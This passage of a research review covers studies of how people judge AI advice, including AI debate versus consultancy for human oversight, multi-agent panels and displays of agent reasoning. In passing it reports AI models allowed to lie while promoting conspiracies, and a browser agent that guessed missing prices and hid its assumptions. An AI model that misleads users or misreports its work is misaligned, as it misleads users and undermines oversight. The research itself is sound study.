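*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. One group saw a verdict with an explanation from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. These verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. Another group saw GPT-3.5's argument that the claim was true beside its argument that the claim was false, with no verdict.

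| Display | Correct where the verdict was right | Correct where the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict with one explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

The two-sided display reduced over-reliance, but people lost much of the benefit of the model's right answers. If $q$ is the share of claims on which the model is right, the two displays do equally well when

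$$0.87\,q + 0.35\,(1-q) = 0.73\,q + 0.56\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 0.60$. GPT-3.5 was right more often than that, so the single explanation was the better display on average. The estimate is rough, with only 16 people in each group. The two-sided display also changed two things at once, since it added a rival argument and took away the verdict. Either change could have made people less willing to accept the model's mistakes.

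Participants' comments suggest that in 41.8% of cases they chose based on which argument was more convincing. One person thought a supporting argument was "trying too hard". In another 26.9%, both arguments supported the same answer, although the researchers had asked for opposite ones. GPT-3.5 sometimes argued poorly for false claims. For example, it tried to refute the statement that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that Neptune has 14. Such failures are useful to readers because they suggest that the side has no good case.

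Readers can't count on such failures now. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. They told the AI either to promote the theory or to debunk it, and allowed it to lie. Several frontier models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the promoting AI as more informative. But a later correction reversed the promoting AI's effect, which suggests that a false argument is less persuasive once someone answers it.

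### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. Two equally capable AI advisers argue for opposite answers, and a person judges between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer. The judge sees rationales in both formats, so the comparison tests the effect of adding an opposing side without testing the effect of showing rationales.

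In the debates that Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judge first marks a factual claim as true or false and states a confidence from 0 to 100. One debater then argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false, both citing sources the researchers supplied, and the judge can then question either of them. After three such rounds, the judge answers again, gives a new confidence and writes a justification.

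A consultancy session begins and ends in the same way, but the judge faces a single consultant, which the researchers randomly assign to argue "true" or "false". The consultant presents its case, answers the judge's questions and finishes with further evidence.

### Judging claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions on questions such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played all the advisers.

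| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Overall, final accuracy was ten points higher with debate, a significant difference. Among sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and probably not significant. The paper's text gives p = 0.2, though a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

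Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy because the second adviser made them less likely to abandon right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They corrected wrong answers equally often, in about 15.5% of sessions in each format. This figure is the share of sessions that ended with a right answer minus the share in which judges kept a right answer they already had.

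The debaters may have achieved this by challenging each other's evidence. Two AI raters both detected conflicting evidence as a persuasion strategy in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

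### One debate per person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom saw a single debate or consultancy session. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, and each question paired a true statement with a false one. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. People in the debate groups read a finished three-round debate, while people in the consultancy group could question the consultant.

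Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028). Consultancy brought no improvement among 80 people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The numbers of people who changed their minds resemble those of Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges:

| Format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

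Again, people corrected their mistakes at similar rates in both formats, but they gave up far fewer right answers after debate than after consultancy. Consultancy still raised their average confidence more, from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the final accuracies are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Two of the other experiments included the same debate step before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other, but neither gain was significant. Across all three samples combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain is still useful, but the final accuracy is only about nine points above the 50% expected from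 guessing.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s might be asked about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing. They note that final accuracy was almost the same as in the group that answered the question under debate. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide to establish that the benefit transferred.

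AI judges benefited less reliably from debate than people did. Among the five proprietary models that judged debates without a planted belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from about 85% to 90%. An aggregator that reads the agents' arguments and picks a winner may therefore not get the benefit a human reader would.

### A consultant is not an ordinary assistant

Consultancy is a harsh stand-in for a single agent. Because the researchers assigned its side at random, the consultant argued for the wrong answer in 230 of Rahman and colleagues' 448 sessions. An ordinary assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right more often than that. Splitting the sessions by whether the consultant was right gives a fairer comparison:

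| Consultant's side | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A right consultant did more for judges than debate, which left them at 70%. A wrong one did great harm. If $q$ is the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, consultancy matches debate when

$$0.84\,q + 0.37\,(1-q) = 0.70,$$

or $q \approx 0.70$. Had the consultant been right 90% of the time, judges would have ended up right in about 79% of sessions, nine points better than with debate.

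This calculation assumes that people would respond to an assistant's own mistakes as they did to assigned ones, but they might resist the assistant's own mistakes less. Carro and colleagues cite their 2025 work, which found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for the side the model favours. An assistant will also tend to make mistakes on difficult questions, where users are least able to catch them.

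Even so, the break-even points from the two experiments (60% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 70% here) both imply that arguing both sides of every question is a poor default when one agent is highly reliable, but becomes worthwhile as reliability falls. Users rarely know how reliable an agent is on a given question, but genuine disagreement among independent agents is a clue. An everyday panel can therefore save opposed arguments for questions on which its agents actually disagree.

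Everyday panels also differ from the two debate experiments in what the second agent contributes. The judge in each experiment knew both possible answers in advance, but a teacher who has seen only $720 learns something from a second agent's answer of $1,020, even before reading the reason for it. Debate adds a rival advocate and that advocate's argument at the same time, so its advantage over consultancy cannot show how much the reasons would add to a panel whose answers the user can already see.

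If one debater always argues "true" and the other always argues "false", the judge learns nothing from their positions alone. Any improvement must come from the arguments, the answers to the judge's questions, or thinking about the claim a second time. Readers in Carro and colleagues' study could not ask questions, so only the arguments and the extra thinking could have helped. No group reconsidered the claim without an adviser, which would have tested the effect of extra thinking directly. But readers did not improve after consultancy, so extra thinking is unlikely to explain the whole gain from debate. This is indirect evidence that opposing reasons can help people judge, at least when the question has two answers and one of them is right.

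### When the debate comes with a verdict

Some systems hold a debate and also announce the winner. *Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, describes ED2D, a system that checks news claims. Two teams of four GPT-4o agents argue that a claim is real or fake, using material the system retrieves from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of judge agents then scores both teams on qualities such as factuality and clarity, under rules that make a tie impossible. The system reached the right verdict on 349 of 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking website Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025.

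Han and colleagues tested how ED2D's debates affected 200 people. Half of the participants judged claims on which the system had been right, and the other half judged claims on which it had been wrong. Each person saw 20 claims, half of them true. Some saw the claims alone, while others saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate and its evidence, the Snopes article, or both. The table gives the share of correct judgements, averaged over true and false claims:

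| Display | ED2D was right | ED2D was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| ED2D's debate and verdict | 80.8% | 47.0% |
| Snopes article | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 71.8% |

When ED2D was right, its debates helped people almost as much as the work of professional fact-checkers. When it was wrong, people did 17 points worse than they would have with no help, even though the transcript contained arguments for the right answer. The researchers had warned them that some explanations might be unreliable and paid a bonus for accuracy.

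A wrong debate also undid part of the benefit of a correct expert article. Weighting each column by how often ED2D is right and wrong gives about 86% accuracy both for people who read only the Snopes article and for people who read the article and the debate. Adding the AI debate to the article would make readers more accurate on most claims and less accurate on the rest, with no net gain. For claims that no expert has checked, where such a system would be most useful, the same weighting gives 73% with ED2D and 65% without it.

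The opposing arguments may have offered so little protection because readers relied on the verdict and skimmed the debate. Alternatively, the correct side may have argued badly in these debates, since the judge agents had ruled against it. No participant in Han and colleagues' study saw only the verdict or only the debate, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

People who had seen ED2D's correct debates also did better on ten new claims without help, scoring 75.9% compared with 66.9% for people who had seen only claims. This suggests that they learned something about judging claims. But they had seen only debates that ED2D got right, so the result may not apply to regular users, who would also learn from the debates it got wrong.

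### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one. Assigning agents to argue opposite sides risks this. If five independent agents consider a settled question, they will probably agree, and the user can treat the 5–0 vote as evidence. If two of those agents debate the question from assigned sides, the result always looks like a 1–1 split. The user can't see that the agents would have agreed, and has to judge the answer from the quality of the arguments.

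The result can look odd, as it does in Carro and colleagues' materials. Several of their topics are not in dispute, such as whether scientists have captured an image of a black hole or confirmed that planets orbit other stars. The researchers still required the debater with the false statement to defend a false view of the whole topic, partly to stop the two sides from converging. In one debate, one side argued that the United States could not have banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s because no working aircraft existed to ban. Its opponent pointed out in the same round that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976.

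After reading debates of this kind, 39 of the 92 people still chose the false statement. Before reading, 54 had chosen it, and only four people switched away from a right answer, so the debates did not create that confusion. The clearest sign of harm is in Si and colleagues' experiment, where people judged 87% of claims correctly when shown a right verdict and one explanation, but only 73% when shown arguments on both sides. Part of that drop may come from removing the verdict. None of these experiments asked people whether a debate had made a question seem more open than it was, so false balance could also be doing harm that accuracy scores don't measure.

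A developer could instruct an opposing agent to raise the best objection it can support and concede when it finds none, instead of arguing at full strength regardless of the evidence. This would restore the clue that readers got by accident from GPT-3.5's failures. The interface could also show how the agents answered before they were assigned sides. A reader who knew that a debate had begun as a 5–0 vote could read the losing argument as a test of the answer instead of as a sign that experts disagree.

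## Sensemaking by comparing reasoning paths, and how much to show

In most of the debate experiments, people chose between a true statement and a false one. The teacher planning the aquarium trip has no list of possible prices to choose from and, at first, doesn't know that residency matters. Before settling on a price, the teacher has to work out what it depends on. This process of building and revising an account of a situation from scattered and conflicting information is called sensemaking.

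### What sensemaking involves

*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) describes the main accounts of sensemaking from several fields. In 1993, Russell and colleagues defined sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. A representation is a way of organising information, such as a table or a timeline. The teacher might use a sum with one line for children and one for adults. If only some of the children are state residents, that sum no longer works, and the teacher needs separate lines for resident and non-resident children.

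Pirolli and Card's 2005 model of how analysts work has two loops. In the foraging loop, people gather and filter material. In the sensemaking loop, they refine an explanation until it fits the evidence. They move between the loops because an explanation that doesn't fit gives them a reason to look for more material.

According to the data-frame account of Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), people need a provisional explanation, or frame, before they can tell which facts are relevant. Facts that don't fit can then change the frame. In the original aquarium story, the teacher expected young children to pay less, so they told the agent the children's ages. Someone who assumes that prices depend on age can easily overlook a note about residents. A rationale that mentions the resident rate may lead the teacher to revise that assumption, which would make the children's addresses relevant.

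Making sense of a situation is different from choosing the right answer. A teacher who copies the majority may get the right price without learning what it depends on, and would be no better prepared if two more children joined the trip. Another teacher may not have a price yet but, having worked out that residency matters, knows to check the class register. RAIR and RSR count only final answers, so studies of sensemaking use other measures, such as how far people's beliefs move, whether they think of alternatives and how they revise their work. None of these measures proves that a person's account is correct.

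Guan and Rieh worry that AI-written syntheses take over too much of this work, so that readers judge whether a synthesis looks plausible instead of using the sources to build an understanding they could defend. They propose a shared workspace that keeps competing interpretations separate, each linked to its evidence, until people decide between them. They have not tested the proposal, but a panel that shows its agents' rationales separately follows the same principle.

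### Lining up the rationales

To compare two rationales, a reader has to match the parts that answer the same question, find where they differ and ask which assumption fits their own case. According to structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of comparison, people notice differences more easily between parts they have already matched. *Escaping the Delphic Trap* (Lei, 2025) reviews this theory and argues that interfaces should invite people to explore the variation in a body of information instead of relying on a single AI-written synthesis.

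A slightly harder version of the school trip shows why the matching matters. Suppose the aquarium admits one adult free for every ten children if the group books as a school, so that five of the six adults get in free. The total now depends on two choices:

| | All six adults pay | Five adults enter free |
|---|---|---|
| Resident child rate ($12) | $720 | $620 |
| Standard child rate ($18) | $1,020 | $920 |

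One agent answers $720 and another answers $920. The $200 gap is a $300 increase from the child rate minus a $100 saving on adults. A teacher who saw only the totals might look for a $4 difference between child tickets, which doesn't exist. Rationales explain the gap only if they cover the same choices. If the first agent writes "I used the resident rate" and the second writes "I applied the school offer", the teacher can't tell which child rate the second agent used.

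The matching also gets harder as the panel grows. Comparing every pair among $n$ rationales takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 3 for three rationales and 36 for nine. A grid with a row for each choice reduces the work, because the reader can look along a row to see what every agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who reviewed 56 papers on displaying alternatives, list two further aids. An interface can highlight the differences between paths, and it can show how much each choice affects the result. In the table above, the child rate matters three times as much as the school offer, so a busy teacher should settle it first.

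### One extreme analysis or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether seeing several reasoning paths changes what people conclude. They chose data analysis because competent analysts can get different results from the same data by making different defensible choices, such as which factors to control for. Statisticians call this branching set of choices the "garden of forking paths". In a multiverse analysis, analysts run many combinations of these choices to see how much the results vary.

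The experiment used two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a fight between capuchin monkeys affects a group's chance of winning. For each, the researchers took nine analyses that experts had specified, with results ranging from negative to positive. The 48 participants knew some statistics but lacked the expertise to build such a set of analyses. They recorded the answer they thought most likely and a range of plausible alternatives, then studied the results, which the researchers described as AI-generated. Afterward, they recorded their beliefs again with the results out of sight.

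For one question, each participant saw only the analysis with the lowest or the highest of the nine results. For the other question, they saw several analyses in a grid, with a column for each analysis and a row for each choice. Half of the participants saw three analyses (those with the lowest, middle and highest results) and half saw all nine.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Standardised effect |
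|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | 0.28 lower | −0.63 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | 0.95 standard units smaller | −0.38 |
| Width of the range people thought plausible | 2% of the scale wider | 0.09 |
| Time spent on the results | 138 seconds longer | 0.96 |
| Mental load from the task's complexity | 0.67 points higher (scale of 1 to 9) | 0.40 |
| Mental load from the presentation | 0.41 points higher | 0.31 |
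| Productive mental effort | 0.18 points higher | 0.17 |

Participants relied much less on an extreme result when they could also see other results, and their final beliefs were closer to the median. They also found the material harder, and there was only a small and uncertain increase in productive effort, the kind associated with learning. The researchers treat a strong shift towards an extreme as over-reliance, but they acknowledge that a set of defensible analyses has no single correct conclusion.

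Both displays offered rationales, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. The extra analyses made the difference, though the note on the trade-offs between the options for each choice, which only the grid had, may have helped.

It is less clear that comparing the reasoning helped people. Participants always saw the middle result when they were shown several analyses and never when they were shown one, so someone who ignored every rationale and chose the middle number would have ended up close to the median. Five participants described anchoring on the median analysis, while four tried to find the single correct one. Seven said the conflicting results made them less certain, but the range that participants considered plausible barely widened on average.

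Participants' plans for further analysis are better evidence that people need help to see alternatives. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, such as a particular factor to control for. Another ten wanted to change the model or the control factors but didn't say how. One of them thought other approaches might be worth trying but was too rusty to think of any.

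Seeing nine analyses seemed to add little to seeing three. People who saw nine gave extreme results slightly less weight than people who saw three (an effect of −0.20) and ended slightly closer to the median (−0.24). They also found the task somewhat more complex (0.22) and reported a little less productive effort (−0.14). Each group had only 24 people, so each estimate is compatible with no difference or with a fairly large one. A small sample of clearly different paths is a sensible default for a panel, but the experiment doesn't establish that three is the best number.

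A single contradictory result did not have the same benefits as a set of results. Among participants who saw one analysis, those whose analysis contradicted their initial belief tended to give it less weight than those whose analysis agreed with it (−0.22). They also found the task more complex (0.38) and reported less productive effort (−0.33). These estimates are uncertain too, but they suggest that some people discount an unwelcome answer rather than examine it more closely.

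About two-thirds of the participants preferred the display with several analyses. Two wanted the AI to mark the option it recommended, and one of them said the other combinations would still be available if they disagreed with the recommendation.

### Choosing the experts and mapping their arguments

In a grid, people compare reasoning paths that someone else has selected. *PERSPECTRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lets users decide which agents to consult and what to ask them. The system looks like an online forum, and each agent represents a researcher from a particular field with its own collection of papers. Users can invite agents into a discussion, start a new thread on a side issue or ask how an agent would argue if it agreed or disagreed.

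A map beside the forum shows how the posts relate. Each link has a label such as "claim", "support", "rebut" or "question", and hovering over the label shows the agent's rationale for that move. The labels save readers some of the work of matching objections to claims, because a "rebut" link connects an objection to the claim it addresses.

Liu and colleagues asked 18 researchers, from undergraduates to postdocs, to develop two short research proposals, one with Perspectra and one in an ordinary group chat with several agents. Participants revised their proposals more often with Perspectra (an average of 5.35 times, against 2.19). GPT-5 rated the proposals before and after on a seven-point scale. Its ratings rose more with Perspectra for clarity (0.87 against 0.39) and feasibility (0.56 against 0.23), but the overall gain did not differ significantly (0.90 against 0.66).

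The researchers also classified the messages that participants sent to the agents. Exploring alternatives accounted for 12.5% of the labels with Perspectra and 1.6% in the group chat. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on about eight instances with Perspectra and one in the group chat. Explicit criticism was about equally common in both (10.9% and 9.5%).

One participant's notes show how an agent's rationale can help someone develop their own account of a problem. While planning a study of how AI affects human decisions, the participant opened the rationale behind a moral philosopher agent's rebuttal. The rationale prompted them to think about different modes of human reasoning, which they added to the proposal's methods. Another participant mostly pasted the agents' text into the proposal when using the group chat, but wrote their own notes when using Perspectra.

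Both systems had several agents, so Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of seeing many agents rather than one. Perspectra differed from the group chat in several ways, including the user's choice of agents, the threads, the map, the rationales and the framework for debate that its agents followed. The results therefore support Perspectra as a whole but cannot show what the rationales added. The researchers also told participants to try every feature at least once, which may have encouraged them to explore more than they otherwise would have.

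Participants found Perspectra about as mentally demanding as the group chat, rating them 3.89 and 3.94 out of 7, a difference that was not significant. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, mental load rose because people went from one analysis to several. In the Perspectra study, participants had several agents to follow with either interface, and Perspectra's better organisation may have offset the effort of learning a more complicated interface. A few participants preferred the group chat for quick questions, and one complained about how much there was to take in before Perspectra became useful.

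### Where readers look

People may not read the opposing views an interface displays, so Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tracked eye movements to see which arguments held people's attention. Forty students explored eight controversial proposals, such as colonising space. For four proposals, they used a system in which GPT-4 played characters with different backgrounds, such as an aerospace engineer and an environmentalist, who debated the proposal. For the other four, they used a search engine that sorts web passages into arguments for and against. Both systems gave reasons on both sides, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting them.

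The eye-tracker recorded usable data from 39 participants. After adjusting for text length, Shi and colleagues found that people using the debate system looked at arguments against their own view 16% longer than at arguments for it. People using the search engine looked at opposing arguments 10% longer, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the debate system was better at reducing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, but a significant result with one system and a non-significant result with the other do not show that the two systems differ.

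Extra attention did not clearly lead people to reconsider. Participants changed their stated position in 60 of 160 cases after using the debate system and 51 of 160 after using the search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). They were less likely to change position on topics they were more familiar with. The debate system shifted more people towards opposing the proposals, but this may be partly because the characters they selected included slightly more opponents (an average of 2.0 per round) than supporters (1.7).

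The debate system also let users generate as many rounds as they liked. Shi and colleagues grouped the 156 debate sessions by how people behaved. In the largest group, with 75 sessions, users generated more rounds than average but spent less time on each. The groups overlapped a good deal, so this is only a rough pattern, but it is consistent with people having limited time and spending less of it on each round when there is more to read.

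### How much people want to see

There may be no single right amount of reasoning to show. Pareek, Govers and Kollerup (2026) had people find information and do logical reasoning with five interfaces to multi-agent systems, each of which showed the process in a different way. The amount that felt "just right" depended on the task, the interface, the person's expertise and how inclined they were to trust AI. People weighed the benefit of seeing more of the process against the effort of reading it. The study was qualitative, so it describes what people found useful but doesn't measure which interface led to better decisions.

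Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge workers who used an experimental multi-agent tool to get other perspectives on a problem. Participants wanted sources or explanations mainly for solutions they didn't already know. They valued responses that matched their own solutions, but stressed that they also wanted the tool to challenge them. A panel could therefore show a short rationale when an agent agrees with the user and a more detailed one when it proposes something unexpected. But a user who made the same mistake as an agent would then see only the short rationale when they needed more explanation.

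Developers and users need different information. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent tools for their own work. When debugging, they wanted to see every step, including what each agent knew when it made a decision. Some recommended giving ordinary users a summary and a plain statement of the system's limits. One remarked that companies publish long lists of what a product can do but very rarely say what it can't.

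The "catch-22" in the title came from an interviewee who thought a business needs transparency before it can rely on a multi-agent system in the long run, but won't ask for it until someone has shown that the system works. Another said people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong. If they are right, developers may leave rationales out of early versions because nobody has asked for them. However, the interviewees described users' needs from a builder's point of view and did not base their recommendations on tests of what helps users catch mistakes.

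### When the process looks reasonable

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran such tests with a single agent that does tasks in a web browser. They varied how they presented the agent's work in three studies, each with 12 technology workers. In the first, participants could watch the agent and review its full trace, which included screenshots and a description of each action.

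In one task, which closely resembled the school trip, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two participants learned that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

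In the second study, the researchers replaced the trace with a summary, but participants could still open the full trace. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots as evidence. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
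|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart was the worst at exposing errors. Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. For example, an agent can open the right website, find the price list and add up the ticket prices, but still get the wrong total because it read the wrong column.

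Six participants praised the specification's list of assumptions. One also liked that it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other two summaries sounded more confident than the agent's work justified. The comparison is only suggestive, because each summary came with different tasks and each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgements. Some participants found the specification hard to follow without the order of events, and they opened the full trace more often when using it.

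The third study was better controlled. It compared the ordinary trace with a new display that combined the specification and the trace, linking each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. They correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new display (in 230 seconds instead of 271).

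Despite the average figures, the new display does not appear to have reduced over-reliance. The reported results imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new one also raised their average confidence in those mistakes from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

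Rows of ticks could have the same effect when a panel's agents share a mistake. Stating an assumption is safer than certifying that a requirement is met, because it leaves the user with a question to answer, while certification implies that the matter is settled.

### One rationale at three lengths

The three invented versions below use the aquarium trip to illustrate what these choices mean for a single agent on a panel. Each explains the same answer of $720, using the original prices without the school offer.

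| Version | What the teacher reads |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The total is $720, at the resident rate of $12 for each child and $20 for each adult. |
| Structured note | **Answer:** $720. **Deciding evidence:** the price page lists child tickets at $12 for state residents and $18 for everyone else. **Assumption:** all 50 children live in the state, which the request does not say. **What would change it:** each child from outside the state adds $6. |
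| Full trace (shortened) | Searched for the aquarium's website. Opened the ticket page. Found an adult price of $20 and two child prices. Selected the resident price. Tried to open the page on group visits, which did not load. Calculated 50 × $12 = $600 and 6 × $20 = $120. Added them to get $720. Checked the sum. |

The sentence takes a few seconds to read, and the teacher can easily scan three side by side. A teacher who notices the word "resident" can question the price. But the sentence doesn't mention the other rate or how much it would change the price, so the teacher has to spot the problem without help and then look up the prices. Keeping the reasoning short is no safeguard either, since one line in the hiring experiment kept people from using their own knowledge about as much as three lines did.

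With the structured note, the teacher can correct the answer for a mixed class without opening the price page. When every agent on the panel fills in the same four fields, the teacher can also compare the agents by reading only their assumptions. However, an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. If it never considered whether prices differ on weekends, the note won't cover weekend prices. Agents may also learn to fill in the fields with something that sounds right, as the essay-scoring agents did when they were instructed to cite the rubric.

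Only the full trace shows that the agent tried and failed to open the page on group visits. A teacher who notices this can phone the aquarium and ask about a discount. But the failure is one step among many routine ones, and the rest of the trace looks so orderly that the teacher may well stop reading before reaching it. With three agents, the teacher would have to find such gaps in three traces and work out which steps correspond.

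A natural compromise is to show the notes and keep the traces one click away. Nobody has yet tested these three versions on the same panel. Designers should not assume that readers will open the traces, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. Anything that could change the teacher's decision therefore belongs in the note, which in this case needs a fifth field for what the agent looked for and could not find.

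## Agency, scaffolding and supplanting

Suppose two teachers read the same structured note about the aquarium trip. One notices the assumption that all 50 children live in the state, remembers that 10 of them don't, adds $60 and pays $780. The other finds the note thorough and pays $720. If asked afterwards, both might say they made the decision themselves.

Both teachers would be reporting perceived agency, the feeling of deciding by one's own judgement. Only the first clearly exercised agency, because what they gave up depended on something they knew and had thought through. A questionnaire can measure perceived agency, but measuring exercised agency requires looking at behaviour, such as whether people use knowledge the AI lacks or decline to answer when they don't know enough.

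### Feeling in charge

After participants had made their 50 predictions, Tsuchiya and Baba asked them to rate from 0 to 6 how much they felt they had decided on their own initiative. On the income task, the average rating was 3.87 with one adviser, 3.14 with three and 4.21 with five. People with three advisers felt least in charge, although three was the only panel size that clearly improved accuracy over a single adviser.

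Participants' comments suggest a reason. One person with a single adviser "referred to the AI but decided myself", while another with three advisers reported switching whenever all three disagreed with them. That rule is a sensible way to use a panel, and adopting it takes judgement, but applying it repeatedly may not feel like deciding.

The dip could also be due to chance. With ten questionnaire items and three tasks, there were 30 comparisons between panel sizes. Only this one was significant, and at the 5% level chance alone would produce one or two. Ratings on the other tasks ranged from 4.20 to 4.78. Every adviser gave an explanation, so none of these ratings show how rationales affect perceived agency.

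Tsuchiya and Baba also found that presenting three advisers in a human-like way raised perceived agency on some tasks but did not detectably change accuracy or reliance. A display can apparently make people feel more in charge without changing what they do. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a similar gap in a game. After a round without AI, people who had used its help earlier rated their success higher than people who had never had it, but they did not reliably play better.

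In the data-analysis experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, five of the 48 participants said that seeing alternative analyses gave them more agency. One felt they had done more of the work instead of accepting the AI's way as the only way. None of the five was among the six participants who could name a specific alternative to try next. This may be a coincidence, given such small numbers, but it means no matching behaviour supports their feeling of agency. Two of the five also wanted the AI to be more opinionated or to mark the option it preferred. Rationales were available whether people saw one analysis or several, so the comments are about the number of alternatives rather than the rationales.

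The job-seeker study by Bhattacharya and Verbert measured only perceptions. The 20 participants rated the three-agent system 34% higher for actionability, 30% higher for trust and 40% higher for fairness than their past experience of hiring. Since that experience often included rejections with no useful feedback, almost any system that gave specific advice might have scored well. Thirteen participants valued having both the recruiter's and the mentor's view.

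Bhattacharya and Verbert suggest that these contrasting views helped to limit over-reliance. Their evidence is self-reported. One participant promised to "trust but verify", for example, but nobody recorded whether participants verified anything. A better sign of agency came from a man whom the system advised to get a PhD to improve his chances of a senior job. He rejected the advice because he had a family to support, which the agents had no information about.

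### Deciding not to answer

Using one's own judgement includes recognising when one doesn't know enough. A teacher who sees three conflicting totals can phone the aquarium before accepting any of them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold judgement.

In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model they used was almost always wrong. If participants stopped saying "I don't know", it could not be because they had learned the answer from the model, as it might be with a good adviser.

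In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, and 6% and 3% when they could ask the AI. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. Those with money at stake earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without and with AI | Right answers, without and with AI |
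|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
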